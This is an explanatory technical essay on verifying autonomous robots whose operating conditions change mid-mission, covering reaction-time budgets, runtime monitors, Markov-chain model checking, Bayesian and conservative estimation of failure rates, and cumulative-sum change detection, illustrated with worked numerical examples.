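# Verifying and Controlling Robots When Conditions Change Faster Than Operators Can React

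## Why an operator can be too late and a robot can be wrong

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions without a person commanding each movement. Many such robots still have an operator who sets the task, watches the robot's reports and can step in. Before a mission, engineers verify the robot and operator as one system, which means showing by proof, calculation or test that it meets a stated requirement, for example that the vehicle never drives into a pit or that the mission fails less than once in ten attempts. Verification relies on parameters, which are numbers that describe the robot or its surroundings, such as how often a thruster fails or how hard the brakes grip. If a parameter changes during the mission, the operator may find out too late to help, and the robot may keep acting on the old value.

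Both problems are at their worst in hostile settings, places that endanger people or machines. The danger can come from the surroundings, such as radiation, deep water or a building about to collapse, or from an adversary who wants the robot to fail. On a battlefield it usually comes from both. The difference matters for prediction because an opponent, unlike radiation, responds to what the robot does. Engineers seem to have written much more about hazards than about opponents. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of verification researchers, describes eleven case studies. Only one, the French Army's CoHoMa challenge, includes an opponent. In it, operators in a vehicle work with robots in the field and must reach successive lines of territory without revealing themselves.

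*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives four reasons for handing decisions to a machine. The place may be too remote for direct human control. It may be dangerous for people to be nearby, "and so difficult for humans to assess the possibilities". The work may be too long or repetitive for people to do well, or it may require reactions faster than a person's. Much of the difficulty comes from the second reason, because the danger that makes a robot useful also keeps away the people who would otherwise see that something had changed.

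A mission at a German chemical plant shows several of these reasons at once. Two weeks after a fire in November 2024, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. Letting in an inert gas meant opening a valve beside the reactor, but nobody could go within about 200 metres. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe how their team opened the valve with a remotely driven robot, two radio repeaters on nearby roofs and a tool made by the plant's locksmiths. The operators could take about ten minutes to drive to the valve because the robot could stop at any point without making matters worse. They could not have reacted in time to a detonation, so they dealt with that risk beforehand, for instance by fixing the tool firmly to the gripper so that it could not drop onto the reactor.

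### The reaction budget

Six things have to happen before an operator can prevent harm. The robot's sensors must register the hazard, the link must carry the data, the operator must notice it and decide what to do, the link must carry the command back, and the machine must act. Together they have to take less time than the harm does:

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{return}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

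In an invented example, a vehicle moving at 3 m/s is 12 m from a hazard, so it would reach the hazard in 4 s. The link takes 0.5 s each way, the operator needs 2.5 s to notice and decide, and the stop takes 1 s. Even without sensing time, the remote command needs 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 s, which is too long. An onboard stop needs 1.2 s, including 0.2 s of sensing.

(This sum is a little unfair to the operator, because it treats the vehicle as if it held full speed until the end of the stop. With even braking it covers 1.5 m in the last second instead of 3 m, and comes to rest after 12 m, exactly at the hazard. But the remote route needs the 0.2 s of sensing too, and that carries the vehicle 0.6 m too far.)

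Slowing down is the obvious remedy. At 2.5 m/s the hazard is 4.8 s away, which leaves just enough time for sensing and the remote command. The vehicle must go more slowly as the link delay grows. Communication delays run from seconds for work on the Moon to minutes for Mars, according to *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026). If the link in the example took five minutes each way, the vehicle would have to travel at about 2 centimetres per second to leave the operator time to stop it. Some places have no link at all. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) describes deep and abandoned mines that have neither satellite positioning nor wireless coverage, so all sensing, navigation and coordination must run on board.

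The operator's 2.5 s is the least certain term in the sum because it depends on the person and on what else that person is watching, and only experiments can determine it. Its importance varies considerably between applications. At the workshop that Farrell and colleagues report, one group scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on how quickly a human would have to take over if asked. Some scored 5 and others 1 or 2, although nearly all the systems seemed similar in risk. The group calls its scores subjective, but they suggest that designers should consider take-over time separately.

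Decisions made on board can still be slow. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, point out that limits on power and cooling can slow a spacecraft's computing, so that the robot acts on older observations. They also distinguish how often a controller issues actions from how old the data behind them is. A controller might send fifty commands a second and compute all of them from one image that is already half a second old, so the reaction budget has to include the age of the image.

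The usual compromise is to let the robot handle whatever has to happen within a second and leave the choices that can wait to a person. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments, which Wang and colleagues cite, astronauts on the International Space Station chose tasks for a robot on the ground, and the robot planned and carried out the movements itself.

### The learning delay

An onboard stop removes the delays from the link and the operator, but it still depends on the robot's numbers being right. Suppose the invented vehicle reaches icy ground that cuts its braking strength to a tenth. It senses the hazard in 0.2 s, as before, and brakes at once, but the stop now takes 10 s and 15 m instead of 1 s and 1.5 m. The vehicle detected the hazard in good time but still hits it, because its model of itself uses a braking strength that was correct a minute earlier.

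To correct such a number, a robot must first gather observations that don't fit the old one, and this can take a long time. Say a thruster cuts out and recovers once every ten hours on average, and damage then makes the cut-outs four times as frequent. The robot will wait two and a half hours on average for the first cut-out after the damage. That cut-out is weak evidence of damage, because an undamaged thruster has a 22% chance of cutting out at least once in that time. Two cut-outs within five hours are better evidence, though an undamaged thruster would still produce them about 9% of the time. Both percentages assume that cut-outs happen at random at a steady rate. A faster processor would shorten the 0.2 s of sensing in the earlier example, but it would not shorten the wait for cut-outs.

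A robot can learn other parameters almost immediately. Braking lightly would have revealed the ice within about a second, though it would have caused a short interruption. The learning delay therefore depends on the parameter, the observations the robot can make, and how the change happens.

Slow drift is hard to see because each observation looks much like the one before. Proton radiation causes this kind of drift in cameras. Wang and colleagues note that it raises the dark current, the signal a pixel gives when no light falls on it, and leaves some pixels switching between levels. As the dose builds up, comparing today's image with yesterday's may not reveal the damage, so the robot needs a reference from before the damage began.

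A sudden change is easier to detect, but it also makes the robot's earlier records misleading. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a satellite with a broken fuel line, where the escaping fuel pushes the satellite off its path. Everything recorded before the break describes a satellite with an intact line, so a robot that averages old and new data will be slow to reach an accurate new estimate.

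When an adversary changes the conditions, past experience can become useless. The CoHoMa challenge, for example, includes traps. If an opponent lays a trap on a track after one robot has passed, that robot's safe passage is no evidence that a second robot will be safe, and it may be the reason the opponent chose that track.

Some states stay hidden from a robot's sensors however long it waits. At the chemical plant, condensate sensitive to friction or shock might have formed inside the reactor, and turning the valve might have detonated it. The robot carried only cameras, which could not show what had condensed inside the vessel. Wang and colleagues note more generally that calibration and plausible reconstruction cannot recover measurements lost to glare or an obstruction, and that the robot may need a new exposure, another viewpoint or a different kind of sensor.

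### Verification before and during a mission

Engineers can verify a robot before a mission and during it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do both, using an underwater vehicle as an example. Before the mission, engineers check the requirements against a model that draws on earlier missions, laboratory simulations and expert judgement. During the mission, the robot updates the model with what it observes and checks again. If a requirement no longer holds, the robot can switch to another control policy or abort. In their design, this second check, called runtime verification, works independently of the software that plans the robot's actions, so that one faulty component does not disable both.

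The second check is needed because the first, a safety proof, shows only that the bad event does not happen if the robot and its surroundings behave as the model describes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) illustrate this in *ModelPlex* with a water tank. A controller measures the level *x* and will run again within *ε* seconds. It may choose any inflow up to (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, where *m* is the most the tank can hold. Their model assumes that the level rises exactly as fast as the chosen flow. Under that assumption, they prove that the tank never overflows, however long the controller runs.

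As an example with invented numbers, suppose a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres and its controller runs every second. The controller may admit up to 0.5 litres per second, which would leave the tank exactly full one second later, as the proof allows. If a worn valve lets in 0.2 litres per second more than the controller requested, the total reaches 100.2 litres and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but its condition was false, so it doesn't establish whether the system is safe or unsafe. When a system departs from its model, "all bets are off," as Mitsch and Platzer put it. The system may happen to stay safe, but nobody has shown that it will.

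Mitsch and Platzer check the condition while the system runs, using a monitor derived from the proof. The monitor compares each measurement with what the model permits and starts a fallback action when the two disagree. In the tank, if the controller asks for a rise of 0.5 litres in a second and the level rises by 0.7, the monitor detects the fault in a single step. Even so, the guarantee needs some limit on how far reality can stray from the model between measurements. Without such a limit, they say, safety guarantees are impossible, and the monitor can only trigger the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage.

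Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can ever have a precise model of the real world, so they verify the robot's decisions instead of the outcomes. Their method explores every run of the decision-making program, under every combination of incoming sensor reports, and tests whether the program ever chooses an action that its own stored information marks as unsafe. For the satellite, they could show that whenever this information places it off its path, the program forms the intention to return. That result holds whatever happens in the environment, but it covers only what the program tries to do. Fisher and colleagues leave the accuracy of the stored information to a separate analysis. The result also gets weaker as the assumptions do. Once they allow for thruster faults beyond repair, they can prove only that eventually either the program's information will permanently place the satellite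 on its path or the program will have told ground control of a problem. In the second case, the satellite depends on an operator again, and on whether the reaction budget leaves that operator any time.

### A three-state Markov chain

Nobody can prove that a thruster will never fail, so many requirements for robots in hostile settings set a limit on the probability of an event. Probabilistic model checking tests these requirements by calculating the event's probability from a model and comparing it with the limit. The model is often a Markov chain, a set of states and the probabilities or rates of moving between them, in which the next move depends only on the present state.

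A very small one will do as an illustration. An inspection robot is working, done or failed. While it works, it finishes at a rate of 0.19 per hour and fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour; over 100 hours of work, in other words, one would expect 19 completed inspections and one failure. The other two states are final. The chance that the next move is a particular one equals its rate divided by the sum of all the rates out of the present state, a rule that Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, include in their definition of the model. Hence

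$$P(\text{failed}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.19} = 0.05$$

If the requirement allows a 10% chance of failure, the robot passes. Real models have many more states, and programs such as PRISM and Storm do the calculation.

Now suppose water leaks into the housing and the failure rate rises to 0.04 per hour. The chance of failure becomes 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, and the robot no longer meets its requirement. The pre-mission calculation still gives 5% because it doesn't account for the leak. Standard calculations assume the rates are known and constant, which also makes drift awkward to represent. The air in the chemical plant corroded the robot's seals and tracks during the mission, but a chain with fixed rates uses the same rates for the tenth hour in such air as for the first. An engineer can add a state for "working with worn seals", but must then find more rates.

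Failure rates are hard to estimate from a robot that is still working. The chance of running for five hours without a failure is 95% if the failure rate is 0.01 per hour and 82% if it is 0.04, so five hours without a failure is weak evidence for either rate. The probabilities of catastrophic failures are even harder to estimate. The 2018 paper by Zhao and colleagues puts them between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, too small to estimate by counting failures in any feasible amount of testing. When such a failure does occur, engineers normally redesign the robot, so the observation no longer applies to the version in use.

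## Learning a robot's failure and success rates during a mission

A working robot collects plenty of evidence about some of its parameters and almost none about others. An underwater vehicle may enter muddy water dozens of times in a mission and can count how often it gets out, while a catastrophe such as a punctured pipeline may never happen in its service life. The 2018 framework by Zhao and colleagues uses a different estimator for each kind of event. For common events, the robot updates a lower and an upper bound as it collects more counts. For catastrophes, it calculates a worst-case estimate from the number of times nothing went wrong. It then puts all the estimates into formulas that engineers derived before the mission.

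### A valve-turning robot in three layers

In Zhao and colleagues' example, an underwater vehicle has to find a valve panel and turn a valve. The Markov chain for this mission has six states in three layers. The top layer covers normal operation, from the search for the panel to the finished task. The middle layer covers unsafe states, such as low visibility in muddy water, from which the vehicle can return to normal operation or fail. The bottom layer covers failures, including catastrophic ones. Engineers can take the top layer from the robot's planning software and the other two from ordinary safety analysis, in which experts list what can break and what would follow. Zhao and colleagues admit that an incomplete safety analysis would leave the lower two layers unsound.

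Most of the transition probabilities are treated as known, and the vehicle learns the other eight during the mission. Four of these describe the search, because the vehicle has two search speeds and each has its own chance of finding the panel and of running into muddy water. A separate planner decides how often to use each speed. In the simulation, the first speed finds the panel in 5% of steps and the second in 3%, so a vehicle that uses the first speed three quarters of the time finds it in 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 3% = 4.5% of steps. Counting the two speeds separately is sensible because a vehicle that kept only the combined rate couldn't distinguish a change in how often it used each speed from a change in the water.

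### Solving the chain before the mission

An ordinary model checker needs a number on every transition and must recalculate the result whenever one changes. The vehicle revises its estimates at every step, so in one simulated mission with 522 transitions it would have to run the model checker hundreds of times on battery power. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) points out that conventional tools hardly meet the time and memory limits that apply at run time.

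Parametric model checking does the difficult computation once, using letters in place of the unknown numbers. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) traces the idea to Daws, whose algorithm labels each transition with a symbol, writes all the routes to a target state as one expression, and turns that expression into a fraction of polynomials. Engineers can do this ashore, where time and power are plentiful, so the robot only has to substitute its latest estimates into the fraction and evaluate it on board.

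A cut-down version of the vehicle's chain shows what such a formula looks like. In each step of the search the vehicle finds the panel with probability *a*, which counts here as success, enters muddy water with probability *b*, or keeps searching. In each step in muddy water it gets back to the search with probability *v*, suffers a catastrophe with probability *x*, or stays where it is. Let *C* be the chance that a searching vehicle ends in catastrophe. It must first enter the mud before it finds the panel, and then either the catastrophe happens or the vehicle returns and faces the same chance *C* again:

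$$C = \frac{b}{a+b}\left(\frac{x}{v+x} + \frac{v}{v+x}\,C\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = \frac{bx}{a(v+x)+bx}$$

Engineers can also see from the formula whether increasing each parameter raises or lowers the result. Here *C* rises with *b* and *x* and falls with *a* and *v*, so its upper bound comes from the highest values of *b* and *x* and the lowest values of *a* and *v*. With invented estimates of 0.04 to 0.05 for *a*, 0.15 to 0.20 for *b*, 0.27 to 0.33 for *v* and 0.00004 for *x*, the chance of catastrophe lies between about 0.00036 and 0.00074, which meets a requirement of at most 1 in 1,000. If thicker mud cut *v* to 0.1, substituting that one value would give an upper bound of 0.0020, and the requirement would fail.

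According to *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (2018), solving in advance takes a great deal of computation and often produces expressions so large that evaluating them is also slow, which largely removes the benefit on a small processor. To address this, that paper solves common building blocks of a model beforehand, and *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (2021) breaks the model into fragments. Zhao and colleagues need neither method because their model has only six states, and they cite work in which modern tools handled models with thousands.

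A more serious limit of Daws's method in hostile settings is that the letters stand only for probabilities, while the states and the arrows between them stay fixed. If the housing springs a leak and the chain has no state for a leaking vehicle, substituting numbers for the letters cannot add one. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) presents a method that instead repeats the check during operation, reusing earlier results to save time. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes robots that carry a model checker, which their control software runs repeatedly as their map of the surroundings changes.

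### Averaging belief and experience

Whichever way the robot does the calculation, it needs current estimates. The standard method is a Bayesian update, which starts from a prior, a belief held before the new data. The engineers state an estimate *p*₀ and a weight *n*₀, as if they had already watched *n*₀ transitions. If the robot then sees *n* transitions, of which *k* are of the kind in question, the new estimate is

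$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,p_0 + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the prior belief and the observed frequency. Suppose the engineers put the chance *v* of getting out of the mud at 0.25, with a weight of 200, and the vehicle then gets out in 32 of 40 steps, a frequency of 0.8. The new estimate is 0.34, which neither the prior nor the data support, yet its standard deviation is about 0.03, the same as before the update. Walter and Coolen (2016) explain in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that averaging hides this disagreement between belief and observation, called a prior-data conflict. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) describes the effect as a "false sense of certainty".

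The remedy that Zhao and colleagues adopt is to start from many priors at once. The engineers give a range for the estimate, from $\underline{p}$ to $\overline{p}$, and a range for its weight, from $\underline{n}$ to $\overline{n}$. The robot updates every combination and keeps the extremes:

$$\underline{p}' = \min_{m \in \{\underline{n},\,\overline{n}\}} \frac{m\,\underline{p}+k}{m+n}, \qquad \overline{p}' = \max_{m \in \{\underline{n},\,\overline{n}\}} \frac{m\,\overline{p}+k}{m+n}$$

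When the data are consistent with the prior, the interval narrows. The prior interval for the chance of finding the panel at the first speed was 0.01 to 0.1, with a weight of 100 to 300. In the simulated missions, the robot found the panel in 85 of 1,566 steps. The rule gives an interval of 0.047 to 0.062, which contains the true value of 0.05.

For *v*, the prior was 0.1 to 0.4, again with a weight of 100 to 300. Zhao and colleagues mention, but do not simulate, a case in which the true value has become 0.8. They attribute the change to a large body of muddy water, which is odd because *v* is the chance of getting back out, and a large muddy area would presumably lower it. If 32 of 40 observations are returns, matching the new value, the lower end is (300 × 0.1 + 32)/340 and the upper end is (100 × 0.4 + 32)/140. The interval is now about 0.18 to 0.51, slightly wider than before. The estimate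 should be less certain here, even though the robot has more data, because the new observations conflict with the prior.

After 400 observations, the interval has moved a long way, to 0.50 to 0.72, but it still excludes the true value. A robot that relied on this interval would plan with a wrong number, even though the conflict had appeared after a tenth as many observations.

Walter and Coolen give a formula for the width that explains both results. If *w* is the prior width and *d* is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest point of the prior interval, then

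$$\text{width} = \frac{\overline{n}\,w}{\overline{n}+n} + \frac{d\,n\,(\overline{n}-\underline{n})}{(\underline{n}+n)(\overline{n}+n)}$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The second is zero unless the data conflict with the prior. It would also be zero if the engineers gave a single weight, so the rule needs a range of weights. In the example, the width rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.33 after about 55 observations, returns to 0.30 after about 167, and then keeps falling while the estimate is still wrong. Zhao and colleagues expect the bounds to keep diverging throughout such a mission, but with this prior that would happen only if the mission ended early. Comparing the observed frequency directly with the prior interval is a better test, because the gap between them persists.

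### Catastrophes that nobody has seen

For catastrophic failures the observed frequency is normally zero, and an ordinary Bayesian update moves the estimate towards zero at a speed that depends mostly on the prior the engineers chose. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can choose a prior well. People judge probabilities accurately when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about failures in critical software.

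Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less information from the experts. They might say only that they are 90% confident the catastrophe is impossible. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this prior allows only two values for the failure probability. It is zero with probability *θ*, and otherwise it is some fixed *q* on each exposure, which here means each step the vehicle spends in the unsafe state.

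The worst *q* lies between two extremes. If failure were nearly certain on each exposure, a few safe exposures would rule it out. If *q* were minute, it would survive any number of safe exposures but would hardly matter. After *n* safe exposures the most damaging value is close to 1/(*n* + 1), which is large enough to be dangerous and still small enough to have stayed hidden. Zhao and colleagues derive a simple upper bound on the expected probability of catastrophe at the next exposure:

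$$E[x] \le \frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,(n+1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n}$$

With *θ* = 0.9 and 1,000 safe exposures, the bound is about 4 in 100,000. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of safe exposures, so reaching one in a million takes about 41,000 of them, and reaching one in a billion takes about 41 million.

The result depends heavily on the experts' claim that failure is impossible. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviews a version for experts who claim only that the failure probability is below some limit. If they are 90% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 safe exposures reduce the worst-case expected failure probability to slightly more than 1 in 1,000. That is about 25 times the bound for experts who have the same evidence and are equally confident that failure is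 impossible, and no amount of further safe operation can bring it below 1 in 1,000.

So the engineers need a good reason to choose the stronger statement. They may have one for software, because a simple program proved correct can be free of faults. The stronger statement is much harder to defend for hardware, because any propeller can fail, and the framework's example of a hazard in muddy water is a higher chance of propeller malfunction.

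Calling the method conservative can also mislead. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a pessimistic-looking prior can lead to optimistic conclusions, because a very bad system soon reveals itself by failing. The distribution that is worst for one prediction may not be worst for another, so the bound on the next exposure cannot simply be reused for a different claim.

Exposures in a robot's mission may also be less informative than the formula assumes, because it treats them as independent. A hundred consecutive steps in one patch of mud are more like one long test than a hundred separate ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to account for doubts about independence in a conservative bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method from cases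 with no failures to cases with rare ones, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case predictions of future operation without failure.

### Safe exposures from before a change

The bound treats all *n* exposures as draws with the same probability *x*. If a change in conditions alters *x*, the earlier exposures are out of date, like the satellite's records from before its fuel line broke. It is safer to restart the count from zero. With *θ* still at 0.9, the worst case then rises from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and falls to about 4 in 10,000 after 100 new safe exposures. These figures assume that the experts would still give 90% after the change, although they formed that opinion about the old conditions.

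The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly strict. It accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They see some merit in the complaint that this is too strict. They say that after a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process one wants to predict, but that small changes rarely make a system much worse, so the record remains relevant to some degree that is hard to quantify.

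*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tries to quantify how much a self-driving car's safe operation in autumn and winter should raise confidence in its safety in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper's assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. After 200 safe summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more safe summer scenarios would.

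That saving is useful to a car company but probably won't help a robot in trouble much. The calculation depends on believing that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and the changes that threaten a mission in a hostile setting are mostly for the worse. Someone must also compare the old and new conditions. The researchers could do this from weather and traffic records, but nobody has such records for the inside of a damaged reactor.

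Littlewood and colleagues show that using an old system's distribution of failure probability as the prior for a better new system gives optimistic predictions, even when the improvement is certain. For example, suppose an old system was equally likely to never fail or to fail half the time. If the old system never failed, neither does its replacement. If the old system failed half the time, the replacement fails once in a hundred uses, so it is certainly no worse. After 20 safe uses of the replacement, the old distribution puts the expected chance of failure on the next use at about 1 in 2 million, because a system that failed half the time would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is about 1 in 220.

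One alternative is to treat the changed conditions as a new deployment and increase the robot's exposure to them gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a scheme for autonomous vehicles, in which operators extend the deployment in stages as safe operation makes the predictions more precise. But a vehicle that is already under the ice when conditions change has to get back out, and it can't limit its exposure to small steps on the way.

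### Forty-nine missions and a fiftieth

Zhao and colleagues tested their framework on 50 missions. Their abstract mentions "data from a real-world deployment" of underwater vehicles, but the body of the paper describes simulated data. They assigned a true value to each of the eight unknown probabilities, guided by information from PANDORA, a project on underwater vehicles that keep working under great uncertainty. PRISM's simulator then generated the missions from these values. The experiment therefore tests the calculations against known answers, but it cannot test whether a six-state chain describes a real vehicle.

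From the first 49 missions, the framework predicted that the next would succeed with a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 and fail catastrophically with a probability between 0.0008 and 0.00155. An operator could accept that the robot meets a requirement of at most 1 catastrophe in 500 missions, because the whole interval for catastrophic failure is below that limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 falls inside the interval, so the evidence is inconclusive, whereas a single estimate would have given a yes or a no.

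Zhao and colleagues chose a fiftieth mission with relatively many transitions (522). During the first 100 steps, the bounds on success and on catastrophe spread apart, partly because the vehicle had not found the panel while searching at the first speed. The bounds drew together again after the vehicle found the panel at step 101. Conditions in the water had not changed, and Zhao and colleagues regard such early conflicts as normal, like getting three heads in the first three tosses of a fair coin. A widening interval is therefore a poor alarm by itself, and tests designed to detect sudden change are needed to separate bad luck from a real shift.

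All 50 missions used the same true values, so the simulation shows how the estimates behave when nothing changes. The update rule adds every past observation to the weight of the prior, so if the water had changed by the fiftieth mission, the vehicle would correct its estimates more slowly than the worked example suggests. The paper's bound for catastrophes in muddy water, 0.000032, implies about 1,300 earlier steps there. The vehicle would then begin the fiftieth mission with an interval of 0.27 to 0.33 for *v* and a prior weight of roughly 1,400 to 1,600. If the true value had become 0.8, the interval would hardly widen, and after 400 steps in the mud it would have reached only 0.38 to 0.43.

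*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same update but caps the prior's weight, however many observations have accumulated. The table applies the rule to a change of *v* to 0.8 for a vehicle on its first mission, one on its fiftieth, and one on its fiftieth that caps the weight at 100 to 300 and updates after every 40 observations.

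| Observations at 0.8 | First mission | Fiftieth mission | Fiftieth mission, capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.27–0.33 |
| 40 | 0.18–0.51 | 0.28–0.34 | 0.33–0.46 |
| 400 | 0.50–0.72 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.65–0.78 |

With the cap, the interval doubles in width after 40 observations and comes close to the truth after 400. But the cap also keeps the estimate from fully settling when conditions are steady, because a run of good or bad luck can always move it. Suilen and colleagues tested this tradeoff on a standard problem with a chain of 30 states, swapping the transition probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs. Of the methods compared, only theirs found the best course of action both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out a rival method with a formal guarantee because such guarantees "lose all meaning" once the underlying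 probabilities change.

Whether *v* rises or falls matters more than how much it changes. A vehicle that underestimates its chance of escaping the mud is too cautious and may fail its mission as a result. If *v* instead falls to 0.1, the vehicle overestimates its chance of escape, because the uncapped interval is still about 0.23 to 0.28 after 400 steps. In the cut-down chain from earlier, with the other estimates unchanged, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is then about 0.0009, within the limit of 0.001. The correct value of *v* would give an upper bound of 0.0020. The vehicle would keep passing its own check until the mission was nearly over.

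More evidence per step would shorten the lag. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) uses observations of the whole system as well as of single transitions, with a fruit-picking robot as its example. A later framework by Zhao and colleagues, tried on an underwater inspection robot, also combines Bayesian learning with probabilistic model checking.

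### A state that the sensors miss

Everything so far assumes that the robot correctly identifies its state. Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that enters muddy water without detecting it. The vehicle keeps searching as if the water were clear, at its normal speeds instead of the slow one meant for mud. They assume that it will never find the valves at those speeds. Its faulty sensors also never report low visibility, so it records only more search steps. The observed frequencies of finding the panel and of meeting muddy water drop to zero at both speeds, and four parameters conflict with their priors at the same time.

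Together, the four conflicts carry more information than any one of them does. In clear water, at the first speed and with the simulation's true values, a vehicle has a 36% chance of going 20 steps without finding the panel, so that alone means little. The chance of going 20 steps without meeting mud is about 1.2%, and the chance of 20 steps with neither is about 0.3%. The vehicle could notice such a run long before the estimates moved, if it checked for one. But the four conflicts are not independent, because at each speed both frequencies fall when the vehicle repeatedly stays in the search state.

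The pattern can also have an innocent cause, such as a vehicle searching clear water where there is no panel. The conflicts show that the model does not match the world, but someone or something else has to find out why. If the sensors sometimes detect the mud, or the vehicle occasionally finds the valves despite it, the frequencies fall less and the pattern takes longer to emerge. Zhao and colleagues argue this case only in words and leave further examples to later work, so they do not measure how often the idea would raise an alarm or fail to raise one when it should.

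It fails altogether when the hidden state doesn't affect the counted events. For example, water seeping slowly into the electronics housing may not change how often the vehicle finds panels or meets mud. Every frequency would stay inside its interval until the electronics failed, and the count of safe exposures would keep growing, which would lower the calculated risk of catastrophe while the real risk rose. An opponent who can feed the sensors plausible readings could deliberately produce the same normal-looking record. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses hidden states more directly, with monitors that learn a Markov model with interval probabilities and estimate the risk from sensor readings. In its experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, particularly those without a model. They still need readings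 that differ between the safe state and the dangerous one, so detecting the leak would require a moisture sensor.

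## Detecting that conditions have suddenly changed

The underwater vehicle on its fiftieth mission corrected its estimate slowly because it gave all its old observations full weight. The delay grows with the length of the record. If 30% of a robot's first 500 attempts at some action succeed and the chance of success then jumps to 80%, it takes another 500 attempts for the overall average to get halfway to the new value, and if the jump came after 5,000 attempts, it would take another 5,000.

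A simpler way to forget old data than capping their weight is to average only the latest observations. A robot that averages its last 50 attempts has replaced all its old data 50 attempts after a change. But such a short average is noisy. While the true chance stays at 30%, the average will regularly vary between about 17% and 43%. A window of 500 attempts narrows that range to 26–34% but takes 500 attempts to replace the old data. Rare events make the tradeoff worse. If an event happens once in 1,000 observations, about 95% of windows of 50 contain none, and if it becomes ten times as frequent, about 60% still contain none.

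A robot can avoid most of this noise by keeping its old data until it has good evidence that they are out of date, then discarding everything from before the change. To do this, it needs a test for change points, the moments when a parameter takes a new value.

### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page introduced the best-known test, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Older quality-control charts judged each observation by itself. According to *SPC slides 7*, a university lecture on the subject, this works for large, abrupt shifts but ignores recent history, which would reveal a small, lasting shift much sooner.

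Page's test keeps a running score *W*. Each observation adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the new conditions than under the old ones, and the score never drops below zero:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_n)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_n)}\right)$$

The robot raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. To detect a rise in the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.8, it adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 to the score after each success and subtracts 1.25 after each failure. Before the change, these steps average −0.58 per attempt, so the score stays near zero. After the change, they average +0.53, so the score climbs. The robot stores only one number and does one addition per observation, which even a very small processor can manage.

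Raising the test's threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated signal whose mean rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have shortened the delay but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

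### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this compromise can get. Much of his early work on the problem arose from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount. He judged a test by its average delay in the worst case, when the change comes after the least helpful run of observations. The approximate lower limit on that delay, which Xie and colleagues also give, is

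$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

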